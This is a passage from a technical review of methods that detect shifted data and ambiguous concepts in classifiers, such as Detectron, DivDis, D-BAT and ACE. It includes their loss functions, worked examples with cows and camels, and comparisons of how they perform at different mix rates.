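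A later method from the same laboratory avoids retraining. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) train a classifier whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each input. In deployment, they sample predictions from this range and measure the largest disagreement with the average prediction. The method needs no training data on site, which helps hospitals with privacy rules. It also raised few false alarms on medical records from after the training period, where the model's accuracy hardly fell.

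However, its results are noisier. On heart disease data with 50 patients, it detected the shift in 69% of trials, with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs. Detectron detected the shift in 82% of trials. The comparison favors the new method, because it ran at a false alarm rate of 10%, while the Detectron figures match those that Ginsberg and colleagues reported at 5%. The new method also can't reveal a concept that the features leave out, because all the variation comes from the last layer.

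### A flaw in the training losses

The quantity to be maximized in these methods is a count of different labels, which gradient descent can't optimize directly, so the methods use smooth substitutes. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, December 2025) proves that the substitutes used by Ginsberg and colleagues and by Rosenfeld and Garg are *inconsistent* when there are more than two classes. This means a critic can minimize the substitute perfectly and still not have the largest possible disagreement discrepancy.

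Let $p_c$ be the critic's probability for class $c$, let $y$ be the deployed classifier's label, and let $K$ be the number of classes. Detectron's loss for a target picture is

$$-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \neq y} \log p_c,$$

which is lowest when the critic spreads its probability evenly over all the other classes. A contradiction needs only one of them.

Suppose the classes are cow, camel and goat, and the classifier correctly labels a certain kind of picture "cow". This kind appears in both data sets, but its weight in the source part of the objective is only 0.6 times its weight in the target part. The best critic therefore contradicts the classifier on these pictures, because doing so improves the target part more than it worsens the source part. But the combined loss is lowest when the critic gives "cow" a probability of 0.375 and the other two classes 0.3125 each, so its most probable label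 is still "cow".

The proposed replacement, $-\log(1-p_y)$, penalizes the probability the critic gives to the classifier's label, regardless of how the critic divides the rest. In the example, the critic can now contradict the classifier by putting the remaining 0.625 on "camel" without increasing the loss. Marchant and colleagues present a proof that this loss is consistent. Yet the even split, where the critic still agrees with the classifier, has exactly the same loss, so the guarantee appears to fail here if a critic's label is simply its most probable class. Counting the contradictions is therefore safer than relying on a low loss.

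The replacement did better in their experiments. On heart disease data with five levels of severity, it raised Detectron's AUC from 0.821 to 0.908 with 10 patients and from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20. With two classes, the old and new losses are identical, so the replacement doesn't change the cow and camel problem. Even with more classes, the proof concerns inputs that occur in both data sets. When the correlation is complete, cross-type inputs don't occur in the source data, and both losses train the critic to disagree with the classifier on them.

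### Inspecting the model instead

Developers could also skip the comparison and try to check directly which features the classifier uses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this approach with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. Adding the same signal to other pictures then changed the resulting models' prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, which confirmed that the models relied on it.

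They tried three kinds of explanation: heat maps of the important pixels, scores for how much a named concept affects the output, and lists of the most influential training pictures. The heat maps highlighted the tag in pictures that had one. But someone who doesn't know what to look for may have only pictures without a tag, and on those the heat maps gave no clear warning. They did even worse with the blurred background. They also tended to highlight the tag when the model didn't use it, so a highlighted patch of grass would be poor evidence that a classifier relies on grass.

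Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who didn't know about the possible signals gave the faulty models a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the explanations, which is more cautious but not a rejection. When the researchers told people what the signals might be, only the concept scores lowered the median to 2.

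For text, newer tools can suggest the signals automatically. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose patterns as short pieces of code, such as a test for whether a sentence contains "never". It keeps the patterns that correlate with a particular label, then uses another language model to remove the pattern from a text without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier was using the pattern.

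They applied this to BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, both trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on one pattern that multiplied the odds of "contradiction" by about ten in the training data. So a strong correlation in the data doesn't show that a model uses it, and two models trained on the same data can use different patterns.

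Editing can create cross-type inputs before they occur in deployment. However, it shows only what the classifier follows, and an edit can change the correct label. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. Patterns such as topic or writing style are also hard to express as a simple test.

Before editing any text, UNMASK screens each pattern by checking whether the classifier mislabels examples that contain the pattern but don't have the label it usually goes with. A fully confounded training set has no such examples. A developer could skip the screening and edit the texts anyway, but would then have to decide which of the many patterns that match the labels are worth testing.

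## Training a set of predictors that disagree

Editing inputs tests only the rules that someone has proposed. The alternative is to train several predictors that all fit the labeled source data but label some target inputs differently, and then examine what they learned. Members of an ordinary ensemble rarely disagree in this way, because they all tend to learn the most available feature. The methods in this section therefore add a second loss that penalizes agreement on the target data.

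Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, write the common recipe as a single objective. For predictors $f_1, \ldots, f_K$, training minimizes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_S(f_k)+\frac{\alpha}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}A_T(f_i,f_j),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_S$ is the average loss on the source labels, $A_T$ measures how closely two predictors agree on the target data, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that second part.

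*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* traces the idea of rewarding diversity to negative correlation learning (1999), which subtracts a diversity term from the loss of an ensemble's combined prediction. A member of such an ensemble can be wrong if the others compensate for its errors. But for detecting concept ambiguity, each predictor has to fit the source labels by itself, because it represents a candidate concept.

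### The near-optimal set

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of predictors that a given network can express. The ones that Lee and colleagues count as fitting the source data form the *near-optimal set*

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_S(f) \le \varepsilon\}$$

for some small tolerance $\varepsilon$. As described earlier, treating predictors as the same if they agree on every target picture reduces this set to a finite list of labelings.

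That list can still be enormous. In the example with 1,000 target pictures, 100 are cross-type. A very flexible network could fit the source data and label those 100 pictures in any of $2^{100}$ ways, or about $10^{30}$. The animal rule and the ground rule produce two of these labelings, and nearly all the others would look random to a person. A useful method has to find the few that make sense, using its disagreement loss and the network's tendency to learn simple rules.

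Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, turn the same idea into a measure of underspecification. The measure is the fraction of a network's possible predictors that belong to the largest group whose members all fit the data but differ from one another under a shift. Calculating this fraction is impractical, so they train as many such predictors as they can and use the number as an indication of underspecification.

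### DivDis

DivDis (Diversify and Disambiguate) trains one network with several *heads*. The shared part, or *backbone*, turns a picture into features, and each head is an output layer that turns those features into its own prediction. All heads learn the source labels. On target pictures, training minimizes the mutual information between each pair of heads:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i,f_j)=\sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}.$$

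Here $p(a,b)$ is how often head $i$ gives label $a$ while head $j$ gives label $b$, and $p_i(a)$ and $p_j(b)$ are how often each head gives its label overall. Training estimates these from the heads' probabilities on a *batch*, the small set of pictures used in one training step.

This differs from the mutual information in the entropy formula, which compares predictors on a single picture and is high when they disagree. The DivDis loss compares two heads across many pictures, and it is zero when one head's label gives no information about the other's. For a batch with equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, it takes these values:

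| Head 1 | Head 2 | Same label | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ground | ground | 100% | 1 bit |
| ground | ground, reversed | 0% | 1 bit |
| ground | animal | 50% | 0 bits |

The middle row shows why the method uses mutual information instead of simply rewarding different labels. Lee and colleagues describe an "adversary" that gives the opposite of another predictor's label on every target input. If the target pictures came from a different camera, a network could detect the camera and reverse the ground rule only on those pictures. The two heads would then disagree about every target picture even though both had learned to classify pictures by the ground.

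Mutual information alone has another bad solution. A head that labels every target picture "cow" shares no information with any other head. DivDis therefore adds

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i)=\sum_a p_i(a)\log\frac{p_i(a)}{p(a)},$$

which is zero when the head's label proportions match the expected proportions $p(a)$ and grows as they move apart. Developers can take the expected proportions from the source labels, and Lee and colleagues found that the exact choice mattered little.

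Each training step draws one labeled batch and one unlabeled batch, adds up the three losses, and updates the backbone and all heads together. In a small experiment with points on a plane, two heads first learned to fit the source data and then diverged, each relying on a different feature. When Lee and colleagues used 20 heads, the heads' straight decision boundaries together spanned the range of straight boundaries that fit the data.

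*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) makes two objections to this loss. The first is that estimating mutual information takes most of the data set, not a small batch. This seems minor with two labels, because two confident, independent heads would show only about 0.01 bits by chance on a batch of 64 pictures. The second, more serious objection is that if every target picture is cross-type, the animal rule always contradicts the ground rule, so the right pair of heads gets the same 1-bit penalty as two identical ones. How well the loss works therefore depends on how often the concepts differ in the target data.

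### D-BAT

Pagliardini and colleagues propose D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), which penalizes agreement on each picture separately. They derive it from the same kind of argument as Rosenfeld and Garg's error bound, but D-BAT keeps the contradicting model as another candidate instead of using it only to estimate error.

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of "cow" from two models. The agreement loss for a target picture is

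$$A = -\log\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)\,p_2\big).$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models' labels differ if each label is drawn from its model's probabilities. Suppose the first model classifies images by the ground and gives a cow on sand a 2% probability of "cow". The loss is 3.24 if the second model also gives 2%, 0.69 if it gives 50%, and 0.04 if it gives 98%.

D-BAT trains the first model normally and then freezes it. The second model starts from new random weights and minimizes its source loss plus $\alpha$ times the agreement loss. Each later model does the same against the average of all earlier ones.

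The agreement loss also applies to target pictures on which the two rules agree. If both models give a cow on grass a 99% probability of "cow", the loss is 3.92, and the second model can lower it only by becoming less certain or giving the wrong answer. Training on the source labels discourages both, so the result depends on $\alpha$. Pagliardini and colleagues used values from 1 down to 0.000001. They needed smaller values for large networks, which can more easily find a shortcut for disagreeing, and for target data that closely resembled the source data.

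They also prove that the method works in a simple case where two binary features each predict every source label, the first model uses only one of them, and the features conflict in every target input. Minimizing the loss then makes the second model use only the other feature. The proof doesn't cover target data that consist mostly of ordinary inputs, where $\alpha$ matters most.

When there are only two labels, a third model can learn little from this loss. Where the first two models confidently disagree, the third has to agree with one of them. If they are equally confident, its average loss is lowest when it gives each label a probability of 50%. This may help explain why Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from training more than two predictors.

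For more than two classes, D-BAT groups the labels into "the class that one model predicts" and "everything else". Marchant and colleagues point out that the resulting loss is not formally guaranteed to be consistent. But if the grouping uses the first model's label and that model is certain of it, the loss reduces to $-\log(1-p_y)$, the replacement they propose for Detectron's loss.

### ACE

ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) applies its disagreement loss only to the pictures on which its heads already disagree most, training them to disagree there more confidently. Daniels and colleagues reason that heads trained on the same data usually differ slightly, and that these differences indicate which pictures the concepts may label differently.

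With two heads, there are two ways to disagree: camel–cow, where head 1 gives "camel" and head 2 gives "cow", and cow–camel. A developer first assumes a minimum mix rate $\bar r$. Training then repeats these steps:

1. **Score the target batch.** For each picture, calculate the probability of camel–cow, $(1-p_1)p_2$, and of cow–camel, $p_1(1-p_2)$.
2. **Select pictures.** From a batch of $N$ pictures, take the $k$ with the highest probability of camel–cow and the $k$ with the highest probability of cow–camel, where $k$ is $N\bar r/2$ rounded down.
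3. **Assign pseudo-labels.** A *pseudo-label* is a label that comes from the model's own predictions. For a camel–cow picture, it is "camel" for head 1 and "cow" for head 2.
4. **Update the network.** Treat the pseudo-labels as if they were correct, add their loss to the ordinary source loss, and take a gradient step.

If $T_{01}$ and $T_{10}$ are the sets of pictures selected as camel–cow and cow–camel, the target loss is

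$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in T_{01}}\big[-\log(1-p_1)-\log p_2\big]+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in T_{10}}\big[-\log p_1-\log(1-p_2)\big],$$

multiplied by a weight that the developer tunes.

Early in training, the heads' differences are mostly noise, so ACE starts with an assumed mix rate of zero and raises it steadily. If the rate rose to 0.5 over five passes through the data, a batch of 64 pictures would supply 3, 6, 9, 12 and then 16 of each kind. In tests, this schedule helped substantially when the assumed rate was 0.5 and the true rate was low, but only modestly when the assumed rate was 0.1.

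Selecting from small batches causes some errors even if the assumption is right. Suppose 5% of target pictures are cows on sand, 5% are camels on grass, and $\bar r$ is 0.1. ACE selects three pictures for each kind per batch of 64, but about 37% of batches contain fewer than three cows on sand. In those batches, it has to give at least one camel–cow label to some other picture.

The assumption that both kinds of disagreement are equally common can also be wrong, for example if camels almost never stand on grass. For such data, Daniels and colleagues use a variant that ranks both kinds in one list and takes the most probable entries.

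### One ACE update by hand

The table shows a single update on six unlabeled pictures, using invented probabilities of "cow". Both heads rely mainly on the ground, but head 2 gives the animal slightly more weight. With an assumed mix rate of one third, ACE selects one picture of each kind, shown in bold.

| Picture | Head 1 | Head 2 | Camel–cow | Cow–camel | Head 1 after | Head 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
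| Cow on grass | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Camel on sand | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Cow on sand, close | 0.20 | 0.45 | **0.36** | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Cow on sand, distant | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Camel on grass, close | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.09 | **0.34** | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Camel on grass, distant | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

Before the update, both heads label the close cow on sand "camel". Their most likely disagreement is "camel" from head 1 and "cow" from head 2, with a probability of 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36, so the cow gets those pseudo-labels. The close camel on grass gets "cow" for head 1 and "camel" for head 2.

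To see the effect, track only each head's weights for the animal (1 for a cow, −1 for a camel) and the ground (1 for grass, −1 for sand), and leave out the source loss. A gradient step changes each weight by the learning rate times the feature times the error, which is the pseudo-label (1 for "cow", 0 for "camel") minus the current probability. For head 2, the errors are 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 on the cow and 0 − 0.60 = −0.60 on the camel. With a learning rate of 0.2, the animal weight changes by

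$$0.2 \times \big(0.55 \times 1 + (-0.60)\times(-1)\big) = 0.23,$$

and the ground weight changes by −0.23. Head 1 moves the other way, by −0.07 for the animal and 0.07 for the ground.

Head 2 now labels the close cow "cow" and the close camel "camel". Its outputs for the two distant pictures also shift in the right direction, although ACE didn't select those pictures, because they depend on the same weights. Its outputs don't change for pictures on which the rules agree. For a cow on grass, the gain of 0.23 from the animal cancels the loss of 0.23 from the ground. The update therefore doesn't conflict with the source labels, and repeating it can turn head 2 into an animal classifier and head 1 into a ground classifier.

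The update works only if the heads differ at the start. If they were identical, the two kinds of disagreement would be equally probable for every picture, and ACE would select the same pictures for both. Each head would then be trained on both labels for the same picture, which would push its predicted probability toward 50%.

### Another pair of rules that disagrees just as often

Frequent disagreement isn't enough to identify the animal and ground rules. The two mixed rules from the earlier table also fit the source data: "both" (the animal is a cow and the ground is grass) and "either" (at least one of these is true). These two disagree on every cross-type picture, exactly like the animal rule and the ground rule. On a target set with equal numbers of all four combinations, the pairs compare as follows:

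| | Animal and ground | Both and either |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with different labels | 50% | 50% |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Label-proportion penalty, per head | 0 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Kinds of disagreement | two | one |

DivDis favors the animal and ground rules, though the difference in mutual information is small. ACE also favors them if it selects each kind of disagreement separately, because the "both" and "either" rules disagree in only one direction. The variant with a single list doesn't favor them.

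D-BAT's agreement loss is the same for both pairs, but the order of training separates them. Once the first model has learned the ground rule, only the animal rule contradicts it on every cross-type picture.

### Training together or one after another

Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both D-BAT models at once, but found this unstable. In their two-dimensional example, joint training produced two fairly complicated boundaries, but not the simple one that ordinary training finds. The simple boundary may be the intended one, so a set of candidates should include it.

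Training one model after another works well if the first follows a single concept. But if the animal and the ground are equally easy to use, logistic regression might give both a weight of 2.5, so that a cow on grass scores 5 and a cow on sand scores 0. Small details, such as the lighting, would then decide how the model labels each cow on sand. A second model trained to contradict the first would have to learn the same arbitrary split with the labels reversed. Daniels and colleagues use this argument to explain why D-BAT does poorly on data sets where neither concept is much simpler than the other.

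ACE updates both heads together, so neither has to keep its initial mixture of features. Daniels and colleagues say it remains stable because, within an update, each head learns from fixed pseudo-labels instead of the other head's changing probabilities. DivDis also trains its heads together. Benoit and colleagues built a version that trains its predictors one after another, to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of training order.

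### Boundaries in low-density regions

A classifier's decision boundary is where its predicted label changes. Many methods that learn from unlabeled data assume that inputs form clusters, that each cluster has one label, and that the boundary should run through the sparse region between clusters. This is called *low-density separation*. If cows on sand form a cluster, a boundary through the middle of it would arbitrarily label some of them "cow" and others "camel".

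ACE's pseudo-labels reward confidence, so they tend to push boundaries away from the selected pictures and out of such clusters. If both heads give a selected picture a probability of 50%, its loss is 1.39. The loss approaches zero only as the heads become certain of opposite labels.

DivDis has no such term, and its heads can reduce much of the loss by being uncertain. On the target set with equal numbers of all four combinations, two identical ground classifiers have a mutual information of 1 bit. If both heads instead gave every cross-type picture a probability of 50%, the mutual information would fall to 0.19 bits, although neither head would have learned the animal rule. A confident animal classifier paired with a confident ground classifier would lower it only a little further, to zero.

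Daniels and colleagues argue that human concepts also tend to have boundaries in sparse regions. They appeal to the *natural abstractions hypothesis*, the idea that different learners converge on similar concepts because of how the world is structured. The assumption of sparse boundaries fits cows and camels well, since few animals are halfway between them, but it fits terrain less well because patchy grass on sandy soil is common. For their simplest test, they replaced the evenly spread points in Lee and colleagues' experiment with four tight clusters. Success on this test shows that ACE can use gaps between clusters, but it doesn't show that real data contain such gaps.

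### Computing cost

One DivDis step takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary training step, because the network processes a target batch as well as a source batch. Additional heads add little compute. On a ResNet-50, a standard image network with over 20 million weights, a simple two-class head adds about 4,000 weights.

ACE has a similar structure, with an extra sorting step. Daniels and colleagues trained their image classifiers for only five passes through the data. The number of ways to disagree grows quickly with the number of heads, though. $F$ heads with two labels each can disagree in $2^F-2$ ways, which is 2 for two heads, 6 for three and 30 for five. Memory can also be a problem with language models, because ACE has to compare a whole batch before selecting anything. To save memory, Daniels and colleagues first calculated all the predictions without storing what a gradient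 step needs, then repeated the calculation with gradients on smaller parts of the batch.

D-BAT trains a separate network for each predictor, so total training time grows with every model. Tuning and training on their three larger data sets took Pagliardini and colleagues about two weeks on a V100, a data-center graphics processor. Separate networks have an advantage when a frozen backbone has discarded information about the animal. No head on top of that backbone can recover the animal rule, but a new network can learn it from the pictures.

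### Doing without target data

Developers may want to look for a second concept before any deployment data exist. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, do this with *input gradients*, which measure how much a predictor's score changes when each input number changes slightly. They train many small classifiers on shared features and penalize each pair by the dot product of their gradients at the training examples:

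$$\delta(f_i,f_j)=\nabla_x f_i(x)\cdot\nabla_x f_j(x).$$

The reason is that a smooth function's gradient at one point approximates its values nearby:

$$f(x')\approx f(x)+(x'-x)\cdot\nabla_x f(x).$$

All the classifiers must give similar outputs at the training examples, so they can differ elsewhere only through their gradients. For example, the earlier linear predictors with weights (4, 0), for the animal alone, and (0, 4), for the ground alone, agree on a cow on grass but not on a cow on sand. A linear predictor's gradient is its list of weights, so the dot product of these two gradients is 0. For two copies of the mixed predictor (2, 2), it would be 8.

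The method can find more than two concepts. Teney and colleagues made pictures from four blocks that each predicted the label. When they trained 32 networks in the ordinary way, all of them used only the simplest block. With the penalty, each block was used by some of the 32 networks. The number of classifiers is hard to choose, because a classifier may mix several features if there are too few and learn only part of one concept if there are too many. Training requires second derivatives but still takes little compute because the classifiers are small, and all the experiments ran on one laptop.

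Two classifiers can have gradients at right angles and still make the same predictions on real pictures. Suppose one estimates the color of the ground from the even-numbered pixels and the other from the odd-numbered ones. They share no pixels, so their gradients are at right angles, but they would label almost every photograph the same way. When Pagliardini and colleagues tried the method with two classifiers on paired digits, it did not recover both features. They suspected that this kind of redundancy was the cause and noted that more classifiers might have helped.

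In the later paper, Teney and colleagues address this in two ways. They replace the dot product with the squared cosine between the gradients. The dot product can go below zero, so more extreme pairs such as (5, −1) and (−1, 5) keep lowering it, while the squared cosine is lowest when the gradients are at a right angle. They also penalize gradients that point away from the variation found in natural pictures. Neighboring pixels usually change together, so this penalty discourages a classifier from using only the even-numbered pixels. But learning how natural pictures vary takes unlabeled examples, ideally including the kind expected in deployment, which the original method did not need.

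The unlabeled inputs can also be artificial. Pagliardini and colleagues searched for small changes to training points that would make two models disagree. This worked in two dimensions, but they warn that tiny, meaningless changes can make deep networks disagree. They had more success with pictures that combined the training digits with unfamiliar objects, though the gains were smaller than with real target data.

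*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs about 30% of the training pictures in each batch, then trains several heads to be correct on the clear pictures and to disagree on the blurred ones. It measures disagreement with the mutual information term from the entropy formula. Training heads to disagree on blurred pictures suits the paper's purpose of detecting unfamiliar satellite and aerial images. It would be counterproductive for detecting concept ambiguity, because the heads would learn to disagree about a blurred cow on grass, which the animal rule and the ground rule both label "cow".

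## Choosing how much disagreement to demand

Training heads to disagree can also go wrong on real target data, because the candidate concepts agree on many of the pictures. Each disagreement loss is lowest at a particular amount of disagreement, so choosing a loss means guessing the mix rate, which is the share of pictures on which the concepts disagree. If the guess is too high, training makes the heads disagree about pictures that all the concepts label the same way, and if it is too low, training can leave real disagreements undetected.

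### One target set, three guesses

Take the 1,000 unlabeled pictures from before: 450 cows on grass, 450 camels on sand, 50 cows on sand and 50 camels on grass. The mix rate is 10%, and each rule labels half of the pictures "cow". An animal classifier and a ground classifier disagree on exactly 100 pictures. If both are always 99% confident, this correct pair gets the following losses:

| Disagreement loss | Disputed pictures at its lowest | Loss of the correct pair | Lowest possible |
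|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis (mutual information) | about 500 | 0.48 bits | 0 |
| D-BAT | 1,000 | 3.53 | 0 |
| ACE, lower bound 10% | at least 100 | 0.04 | 0 |
| ACE, lower bound 50% | at least 500 | 7.39 | 0 |

The DivDis loss is lowest when the heads disagree on about 500 pictures, because two confident heads with balanced labels are independent when they agree on half the pictures. A second head could reach 500 disagreements by labeling the 100 cross-type pictures by the animal and reversing the labels of 400 ordinary ones. Four fifths of the disputed pictures would then be cows on grass and camels on sand, and a person reviewing them might conclude that the heads were making random mistakes.

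The opposite error occurs when the concepts differ more often than the loss is designed for. If 900 of the 1,000 pictures were cross-type, the DivDis loss would be lowest with 400 of those 900 undisputed. With ACE, 100 disputed pictures would be enough to meet a 10% lower bound.

### How the source labels limit the damage

Training also includes the source loss, which penalizes a head for calling a cow on grass a camel. How much protection this gives depends on the weight $\alpha$ of the disagreement loss, and for D-BAT the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that the first model is certain about every picture, and that the second cannot tell a source picture of a cow on grass from a target one. Cows on grass make up half of the source data and 45% of the target data. If $p$ is the second model's probability of "cow" for them, their contribution to the total loss is

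$$-0.5\log p-0.45\,\alpha\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 1/(1+0.9\alpha)$. At a weight of 5, $p$ is 0.18 and the model gets its own training pictures wrong. At a weight of 1 it is 0.53, and at 0.1 it is 0.92. The label is correct for any weight below about 1.1, even though the model is less confident than it should be. A cow on sand has no source pictures to counteract the disagreement loss, so even a small weight favors the label "cow".

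This is a reason to use a tiny weight, but the disagreement loss then barely affects the second model's training, so that model may learn the ground rule anyway. In tests on pictures that pair a digit with a car or truck, Benoit and colleagues found that larger weights generally gave better accuracy. The protection also disappears if the network can tell source pictures from target ones, for example because they were taken with different cameras.

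Developers can also limit disagreement by stopping training early. In *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020), each ensemble member learns the correct source labels while also trying to fit a single label to the whole unlabeled set, such as "cow" for one member and "camel" for another. If the unlabeled set includes a camel on sand, the label "cow" contradicts many similar source pictures, so it acts like a labeling error. The paper proves, in a simplified setting, that stopping early keeps the network from fitting such errors.

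This requires guessing when to stop instead of guessing the mix rate. It suits the paper's goal of detecting novelty, but a member that calls every unfamiliar picture "cow" has not learned to recognize cows.

### When the correct concepts have the lowest loss

Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if no prediction can score better than the truth. Daniels and colleagues apply this test to the three disagreement losses, treating the correct pair of concepts as the truth, and prove one proposition for each loss.

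**DivDis is proper only at one mix rate.** Let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of target pictures that the two concepts label "cow". That mix rate is

$$r^* = a(1-b)+(1-a)b.$$

Mutual information is never negative, and some pairs of predictors reach zero, so the correct pair can have the lowest loss only if its mutual information is also zero, which means the two concepts are independent. In that case, the chance that the first gives "cow" and the second "camel" is $a(1-b)$, the chance of the reverse is $(1-a)b$, and their sum is $r^*$. Conversely, the mix rate always equals $r^*$ minus twice the covariance of the two concepts. If the mix rate equals $r^*$, the covariance is zero, which implies independence for two-valued labels.

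D-BAT is proper only at a mix rate of 1, when the two concepts conflict on every target picture. Its average loss is zero only if the two labels are certain to differ on every target picture, so the correct pair can't reach zero at a lower mix rate.

ACE is proper whenever its lower bounds are true. Suppose it selects 50 pictures as camel–cow and at least 50 really are. The correct pair ranks those pictures first and gives them the assigned labels, so its loss is zero. If ACE selects 51 and only 50 exist, at least one selected picture has a label that contradicts a correct concept, so the loss is above zero.

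$r^*$ is 0.5 when the labels are balanced, but it changes with the label proportions. Daniels and colleagues calculated it for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair color is the intended concept and gender is the other. When they set the mix rate to 0.75, $r^*$ was also 0.75, so the DivDis loss for the correct pair was zero at 0.75, not at 0.5.

ACE's condition applies to each kind of disagreement separately. In the CelebA target data with a mix rate of 0.5, one kind makes up 49% of the pictures and the other 1%. A lower bound of 10%, split evenly, would require 5% of each, which is too high for the rarer kind. The single-list variant avoids this problem. The proof also does not account for errors from selecting within small batches.

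A proper loss isn't necessarily useful. Daniels and colleagues point out that the ordinary training loss is trivially proper, because the correct concepts fit the source labels perfectly, but so do many other rules. An improper loss can also produce the right labels, as in the example where D-BAT with a weight of 0.1 gave a cow on grass a 92% probability of "cow".

### A decision boundary that turns with the mix rate

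Benoit and colleagues got a matching result when they examined which predictor each method finds. They measured the "spurious ratio", which is one minus the mix rate. Their inputs are points in a square, with horizontal position $x_1$ and vertical position $x_2$ both between −1 and 1. The intended rule depends on whether a point is left or right of center, and the unintended rule depends on whether it is above or below center. The training points come only from the upper left and lower right quarters, where the rules agree.

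The first model is assumed to learn the unintended rule, which has a horizontal boundary. The second may use any straight boundary through the center, and the correct one is vertical. Benoit and colleagues prove what happens at two mix rates:

| Mix rate | D-BAT's second model | DivDis's second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the rules always conflict) | vertical, correct | diagonal |
| 0.5 (the rules are independent) | the first model with its labels reversed | vertical, correct |

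The DivDis column describes their sequential version, DivDis-Seq. At a mix rate of 1, all the unlabeled points lie in the other two quarters. A diagonal line lets the second model disagree with the first on exactly half of them, as the loss requires. For a mix rate $r$ between 0.5 and 1, the boundary's angle to the horizontal is

$$90^\circ-\arctan\frac{2r-1}{r}.$$

This gives 90° at a mix rate of 0.5, about 56° at 0.75 and 45° at 1. On points spread evenly over the whole square, those boundaries would be 100%, 83% and 75% accurate. All three fit the training data perfectly, so source accuracy would not reveal the error.

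The D-BAT half of the proof is less convincing. It assumes that predictors are completely certain, so agreeing on a single target point makes the loss infinite, and D-BAT gives up fitting the source labels whatever the weight. But with the usual logarithmic loss, a certain but wrong prediction on a training point would also make the loss infinite. The experiments are better evidence. With 500 training points and 5,000 unlabeled ones, linear classifiers behaved as the proposition predicts, and small neural networks showed the same pattern. Benoit and colleagues offer no proof for the original DivDis, but it also found both rules at a mix rate of 0.5 and missed the intended one at 1.

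They then repeated the test with pictures that pair a digit with a car or truck. D-BAT was most accurate at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other mix rates. They used large disagreement weights, 5 for D-BAT and 50 for DivDis, to see what happens when training fully minimizes the disagreement loss. But choosing the best weight for each mix rate didn't change the pattern.

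The effect was much smaller on CelebA:

| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method still did best where the theory predicts, but moving between mix rates of 1 and 0.5 lowered scores by less than two points. These results don't cover mix rates between 0 and 0.5, a range that includes any deployment where conflicts are uncommon.

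### Six data sets at five mix rates

Daniels and colleagues covered part of that range, with mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They used six data sets with complete correlations: points in four clusters, digits paired with clothing, digits paired with vehicles, Waterbirds, CelebA, and sentence pairs in which negation words predict contradiction. They ran each method three times per setting and measured how accurately its two heads recovered both concepts, compared with ordinary training. They used test labels to match each head to a concept.

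| Method | Where it did best | Where it did worse |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, lower bound 10% | at 0.1, ahead of all other methods | accuracy fell as the mix rate rose |
| ACE, lower bound 50% | at 0.5 and above, ahead of all other methods | poor below 0.5 |
| DivDis | at 0.5 | on either side of 0.5 |
| D-BAT | at 1 | low median accuracy at every mix rate |

ACE with the 10% bound got worse at high mix rates, even though the bound was still true there. A bound far below the true rate can be met by a head that mixes the two concepts. If all 1,000 target pictures are cross-type, ACE requires only 100 disagreements, and a head that uses the animal in close-ups and the ground everywhere else could supply them. So the bound has to be fairly close to the real mix rate as well as true.

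The comparison is somewhat unfair to D-BAT. Daniels and colleagues tuned each method's disagreement weight once per data set, usually at a mix rate near 0.5, and kept it for the other rates, although they expect D-BAT's best weight to depend on the mix rate. Their weight for Waterbirds was 0.15, whereas Pagliardini and colleagues had found 0.0001 best on the original version of that data set.

Using ACE also required guessing whether the two kinds of disagreement are equally common. Daniels and colleagues selected each kind separately on the three balanced data sets and used the single list on the other three. When they swapped the variants, results were much worse on both groups.

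### Estimating the mix rate without target labels

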